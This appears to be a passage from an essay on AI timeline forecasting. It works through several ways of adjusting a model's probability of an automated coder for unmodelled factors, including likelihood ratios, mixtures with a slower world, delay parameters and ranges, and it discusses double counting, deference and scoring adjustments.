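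A critical reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a term, since people misuse "truth" too. The reviewer found the distinction between outside and inside views extremely helpful, and thought that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Another reader still used "outside view" for arguments from broad patterns and "inside view" for arguments about how something works. Forecasts are easier to check when forecasters name their method, whoever is right about the terms. For example, Kokotajlo said in August 2026 that he had deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, so a reader who doesn't share his respect for them can undo the resulting change to his forecast.

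### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to demand a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the alternative of representing a person's belief by a set of probabilities. One can picture the set as a committee whose members each have a precise opinion that fits the evidence.

Giving a range of probabilities can distinguish two situations in which a forecaster might give the same single probability. If you have watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, you should give heads 50% on the next toss. If you know nothing about a coin, which may be heavily biased, symmetry also suggests 50%. The evidence is equally balanced in both cases, but there is much more of it in the first. A forecaster who uses ranges says 50% for the first coin and "anywhere from 0 to 100%" for the second.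 A defender of single probabilities can reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives, because one more toss should change your probability for the second coin much more than for the first.

Someone with weak evidence about AGI by 2032 might give it a range of 10–60%. To update, she applies Bayes' rule to every probability in the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 turns 10% into 25% and 60% into 82%, so her new range of 25–82% is higher but also wider.

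This method prevents learning if a forecaster starts with the full range from 0 to 100%, because no amount of ordinary evidence will narrow it. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, while others argue that complete ignorance is never a reasonable state of belief. The forecaster can avoid the problem by starting with a narrower range, but she then has to justify its endpoints.

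Ranges also make decisions harder. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone who gives heads a probability of 0–100% may value each bet at anywhere from −$10 to $15, and so may turn down both. Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. Other philosophers found decision rules that forbid refusing both bets, as Elga acknowledged in a correction, but those rules give odd results in other cases.

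A simpler objection to giving a range for timelines is that the forecaster has invented two numbers instead of one. A government that would act at 30% can't decide what to do from a range of 10–60%, and a forecaster who always gives wide ranges is hard to score. Still, a range shows readers that the evidence is thin, which "35%" alone would not. The forecaster could also give a best guess, so that others can score it, and say how far a reasonable person might differ from it.

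### A list beside the model's output

Another compromise is to publish the model's result unchanged and list the missing considerations next to it in words. For example, a report could give a median of 2030 and note that the model ignores data shortages and regulation, which would delay AGI, and faster chip production, which would bring it forward. This keeps the judgements separate from the model's result. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want forecasters to explain their evidence and methods, so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough.

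A list of considerations doesn't show how much each one matters. *My AI vibes are shifting* listed considerations that had changed and lowered its probability of doom from 5% to 1%. A reader replied that it wasn't clear why those considerations added up to that drop. Halstead's adjustments in August also left this unexplained.

Leaving out the final number would not solve this. Readers would have to weigh the list themselves, and two of them could reach dates ten years apart without knowing they disagreed. If the forecaster instead estimates the size of each item's effect, readers can see what she thinks and dispute it item by item, but she is making up numbers again.

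## One adjustment for unmodelled factors, worked in five ways

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead lowered the AI Futures Model's probability of an Automated Coder (AC) from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He gave reasons but did not quantify them. METR's November report has since made these figures out of date, but they are a good example because he published the probabilities before and after the adjustment.

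A forecaster could reach Halstead's 60% in at least five ways, and each requires her to state something different. The table and the calculations below use Halstead's percentages, with "nearly 90%" rounded to 90%. All the other assumptions are illustrative.

| Method | What the forecaster states | By January 2030 | By January 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 70% | 90% |
| Direct shift | Only the new figures | 60% | 80% |
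| Likelihood ratio | The odds fall by factors of 0.64 and 0.44 | 60% | 80% |
| Mixture | A 20% chance of a slower world than the model's | 60% | 80% |
| New parameter | A 40% chance of a two-year delay | 60% | 88% |
| Range | A chance of a slower world between 0 and 60% | 40–70% | 60–90% |

### Subtracting points

Halstead used a direct shift. Readers can score the result one day, but they can't check the reasoning behind its size.

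Cutting ten points at the later date is a much stronger claim than cutting ten points at the earlier one. The later cut doubles the chance that there is still no AC, from 10% to 20%, while the earlier cut raises it by a third, from 30% to 40%. A forecaster who subtracts points by feel can easily miss this difference.

Companies have tested this kind of adjustment on a large scale, because their planners often overrule the software that predicts sales. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) analysed about 147,000 such forecasts. It found that the planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. An earlier study of four companies, described in the research survey *Forecasting* (2020), found that large adjustments helped more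 than small ones, which is a reason to leave a forecast alone when the only arguments for changing it are minor.

Halstead changed a whole distribution, which is closer to what economists do when they forecast growth or inflation. *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?* (Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell, 2021) found that short-range forecasts got worse when economists used their judgement to set the width of the distribution, but that such judgements could improve longer-range forecasts of extreme outcomes. Overall, the statistical models were hard to beat. Timeline models deserve less trust because nobody has fitted them to decades of outcomes, so the case for adjusting them is stronger, though there is less evidence about how to do it.

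### Multiplying the odds

A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule has to say how strongly her evidence favours a late AC. The first cut, from 70% to 60%, takes the odds from 7 to 3 down to 3 to 2, which multiplies them by 1.5/2.33 = 0.64. The second, from 90% to 80%, takes them from 9 to 1 down to 4 to 1, a factor of 0.44.

It may seem odd that one argument has two likelihood ratios. The reason is that "by January 2030" and "by January 2035" divide the possible futures in different places. Splitting the forecast into three periods shows this:

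| AC arrives | Model | Adjusted | Adjusted ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030–2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | 2 |

The last column shows how well the evidence fits each period, relative to the others. For the 2030 question, the forecaster compares 0.86 with the average for the two later periods, weighted by the model's probabilities:

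0.86 / ((20 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 30) = 0.64

For the 2035 question, the middle period moves to the early side:

((70 × 0.86 + 20 × 1) / 90) / 2 = 0.44

So the evidence is the same in both cases. A forecaster who applied 0.64 at both dates would get 85% instead of 80% by January 2035.

The table also turns the adjustment into a claim that people can dispute: the evidence is 2.3 times as probable if the AC arrives after 2034 as if it arrives before 2030. Halstead did something equivalent when he forecast TED-AI. According to the AI Futures Project, he reweighted the model's simulations to match his adjusted AC forecast. With these three periods, a simulation in which the AC arrives after 2034 would count 2.3 times as much as one in which it arrives before 2030, so his unexplained cut also affects his TED-AI date.

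The forecaster can also give each reason its own ratio. Suppose good results on AI's research taste get 1.2, a possible bottleneck in AI's judgement and trustworthiness gets 0.9, and unknown problems get 0.6. The product is 0.65, which lowers the probability from 70% to 60%. A reader who doesn't believe in the bottleneck can remove the 0.9 and get 63%.

However, the last of these ratios is hard to interpret. Test results are evidence because they could have come out differently. "There may be problems I haven't thought of" was just as true before anyone ran the model, so it isn't clear what observation the 0.6 refers to. Such doubts fit better into a calculation that includes the probability that the model is wrong.

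### Allowing for a wrong model

Let X be the event that an AC arrives by some date, and let A mean that the model is sound. X can happen with a sound model or with an unsound one, and adding the probabilities of the two cases gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The model supplies only P(X|A). Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is unsound and the world is slower than it predicts, with a 20% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 40% by January 2035. Then

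By January 2030: 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 60%

By January 2035: 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 80%

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this formula to safety reports on dangers such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

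Such small doubts hardly affect a moderate probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of the slower world would lower Halstead's 70% only to 69.95%. To lower it to 60%, the forecaster needs a weight w on the slower world of

w = 0.10 / (0.70 − s)

where s is the chance of an AC by January 2030 in that world. Even if s is zero, w is 14%. If s is 50%, w is also 50%. The two published percentages can't tell readers which combination the forecaster has in mind, so she has to state at least one of these numbers.

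Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that an argument is sound by considering three things separately: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model ignored a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are also common, and audits have found mistakes in around 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

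For a timeline model, the theory might be that more effective compute keeps making AI more capable, and the model might be a set of equations for how companies do research. Suppose a forecaster gives the theory a 90% chance of being adequate, the equations a 93% chance if the theory is adequate, and the code a 96% chance. The chance that all three are sound is then 0.90 × 0.93 × 0.96, or about 80%. Critics can argue about each part separately. For example, the coding mistake in the *AI 2027* model is a reason to doubt the 96%.

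The riskiest step in this method is assuming that an unsound model must be too fast. METR's November estimate was a surprise in the other direction. Suppose the forecaster splits her 20% equally between the slower world and a faster one with a 95% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 99% by January 2035. Her answers become 68% for 2030 and 86% for 2035, so most of the adjustment at the earlier date disappears.

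General doubt about a model lowers very high probabilities, because there is much more room below them than above. Ord and colleagues point out that it raises very low ones for the same reason. This is a fair argument for some reduction at 90% and a weaker one at 70%. At 50%, doubt alone gives no reason to move either way. A forecaster who wants to take ten points off a 70% forecast therefore needs a specific reason to expect delay.

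### Adding a delay to the model

A specific reason can go into the model as a new parameter. Suppose the model gave a 45% chance of an AC by January 2028, and the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a shortage of training data will delay everything by two years. If the delay happens, an AC arrives by January 2030 only in the simulations that had it by January 2028, so the new probability is

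0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%

This matches Halstead's first figure but not his second, 80% by 2035. If the model gave 84% by January 2033, the same delay would lower the 2035 figure only to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 84% = 88%. No possible 2033 probability would lower it to 80%, because the 2033 probability can't be below the 70% for 2030, and even 70% would give 82%.

The forecaster could match both figures by assuming an 11% chance of a two-year delay and a 10% chance of a delay of ten years or more. Halstead's cut therefore makes more sense as a small chance of a long delay than as a large chance of a modest one. The direct shift hides this difference, which matters to anyone planning for the 2030s.

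A named delay is also easier to investigate, since people can look for signs of a data shortage. But in the simple calculation, everything stops for two years and then continues as before. Companies would keep buying chips during a data shortage, so progress might be unusually fast once the shortage ended. Building the shortage into the model's equations would account for this, but it would require more guessed inputs and more code that could contain errors.

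### Giving a range

If the forecaster doesn't trust her 20% weight on the slower world, she can try different values. With the same chances of an AC in that world as before, the result for January 2030 is

P = 0.70 − 0.5w

which falls from 70% when w is zero to 40% when w is 0.6. For January 2035 it falls from 90% to 60%. Unlike a bare range of 40–70%, this shows readers which assumption they need to change to get from one end to the other.

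The range still depends on choices it doesn't show. The forecaster chose 0.6 as the highest reasonable weight and kept the 20% chance of an AC in the slower world fixed. The upper end is the model's own forecast, because she considered only ways the model could be too fast. Someone who thinks the model might be too slow would need a range that extends above 70%.

### Counting the same thing twice

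All five methods go wrong if the model already contains the factor the forecaster is adjusting for. Halstead noticed this problem with one of his own reasons. He thought weaknesses in AI's judgement and trustworthiness might hold back the AC, but these weaknesses had already made AI less useful to engineers, so the measured trend in coding uplift "should already" reflect them.

Suppose the part of uplift above 1 doubles every five months, and would double every four months without this bottleneck. The five-month figure already includes the bottleneck, so a forecaster who lengthens it to 6.25 months to account for the bottleneck counts it twice. If the AC is 4.25 doublings away, her predicted date will be more than five months too late.

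An adjustment is justified only if the bottleneck will get worse. Halstead also gave an argument that it will. If an AC needs both technical skill and good judgement, and judgement improves more slowly, then weak judgement will hold AI back more as the gap grows. So the forecaster should estimate how much the trend will slow from now on, and leave out any slowing the bottleneck has already caused.

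Improving the model can also cause double counting. In August, the AI Futures Project began to account for the time it takes to train a new AI before a better algorithm is of any use, which somewhat slowed predicted progress after the AC. Anyone who had been adding time for missing steps of this kind should now add less.

Other people's opinions cause a similar problem. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates it with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each raises their estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the right combined estimate is 2/3. If they saw different tosses, it is 3/4, because there are two pieces of evidence. Someone who hears only the experts' estimates can't tell which combined estimate is right.

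Forecasters are often in the first situation. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) notes that experts commonly share information because their models or training are similar. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that everything people know about timelines comes from the same ten or so people, whose views others then treat as independent.

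Kokotajlo's doubling time for coding uplift shows how this could happen. He raised it from 3.5 months to 5, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Suppose, leaving Greenblatt aside, that Lifland's figure was 6.5 months and Kokotajlo moved halfway towards it. A reader who then averages Kokotajlo's 5 with Lifland's 6.5 gets 5.75, unintentionally giving Lifland's opinion three quarters of the weight. The average of their original figures, 3.5 and 6.5, is 5.

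Forecasters can prevent this by publishing the forecasts they held both before and after deferring to anyone, though this is difficult. One forecaster, commenting on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, gave both forecasts but found them hard to separate because the first came from talking to many people.

### Looking for reasons in one direction

Even if every reason is valid and separate, the search for them can be biased. Suppose a forecaster who feels that 70% is too high lists ten possible delays, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Together they lower her forecast to 58%. If she had felt that 70% was too low and listed ten equally strong reasons for faster progress, her forecast would have risen to 80%. Either list would look reasonable by itself, but her initial feeling determines which one she writes.

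Economists' forecasts show a pattern that fits this. Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, studied predictions of US growth figures that the government was about to publish and then revise. Economists who adjusted the first prediction up or down tended to adjust the next two in the same direction. Judgement improved accuracy for fewer than a third of them. Pedersen couldn't see the economists' models and used their median prediction as a stand-in, so some of what he counts as judgement may be differences between models.

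In April 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland set his date for AC or superhuman coder later than his model's. He may well have been right each time. But if a forecaster expects to make the same correction every time, she should build it into the model, where other people can test it.

Fildes and colleagues found that planners who lowered a sales forecast usually improved it, while those who raised one were more likely to make it worse. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of the reasons people give in forecasting tournaments, also cites evidence that upward adjustments are more prone to optimism. These findings don't favour later dates for AI. Although Halstead's cut lowers a probability, it also raises the chance of no AC by January 2030 from 30% to 40%. Sales planners may raise forecasts because they hope to sell more, but it isn't obvious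 which direction is the hopeful one for AI timelines.

A better protection is to have someone argue the other side. Ord and colleagues recommend a "blue" team that tries to estimate a risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to show that the danger is real, with repeated rounds of criticism. For a timeline, one person could look for reasons to expect an earlier AC and another for reasons to expect a later one, before either suggests a number.

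### Safeguards

Choosing inputs without looking at the results, as the August forecasters tried to do, makes it harder to steer a model towards a date one already believes in. But it didn't protect Halstead's final adjustment, which he based on how the output felt. He could have protected it by writing down, before he saw the 70%, the chance that the model was too fast and what he would expect if it was. If the calculated answer still felt wrong, he could have published it next to the one he preferred.

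Sensitivity tests show which guess affects the forecast most. In the mixture for January 2030, adding ten percentage points to the weight on the slower world lowers the forecast by five points, while taking ten points off the chance of an AC in that world lowers it by only two. So the forecaster should spend more time on how likely the slower world is than on how slow it would be.

Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their adjustment. In the discussion of its April update, the AI Futures Project named one such observation: if METR's trend were very obviously speeding up, its forecasters would move to much earlier dates. The mixture allows a more exact commitment. Suppose the forecaster expects coding uplift to keep up its present pace until mid-2027 with 80% probability if the model is sound, but only 30% in the slower world. If the pace holds, the weight on the slower world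 falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 9%

and the forecast for January 2030 rises to about 66%. If the pace drops, the weight rises to 47% and the forecast falls to about 47%. This is a simplification, because the news would also change the chances within each world. But she has committed herself before knowing the result, so she can't later decide that a slowdown was unimportant.

Finally, she should record the model's output, her adjustment and the reason for it, so that people can score the adjustment separately. If an AC arrives by January 2030, the model's 70% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and Halstead's 60% gets 0.16, so his cut makes the forecast worse by 0.07. If no AC arrives by then, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so the cut improves the forecast by 0.13. The cut improves the score on average if the true probability is below 65%.

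Forecasters would learn more from many such comparisons, which they could get by adjusting the model's predictions of time horizons, coding uplift and revenue a few months ahead. With enough comparisons, they could correct for the biases in their own adjustments. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from planners' adjusted forecasts made those forecasts more accurate.

The record also has to state how each question will be settled. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions its author made that January, including one that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By August the author thought this prediction had clearly failed, but a closer look showed the answer was more ambiguous.
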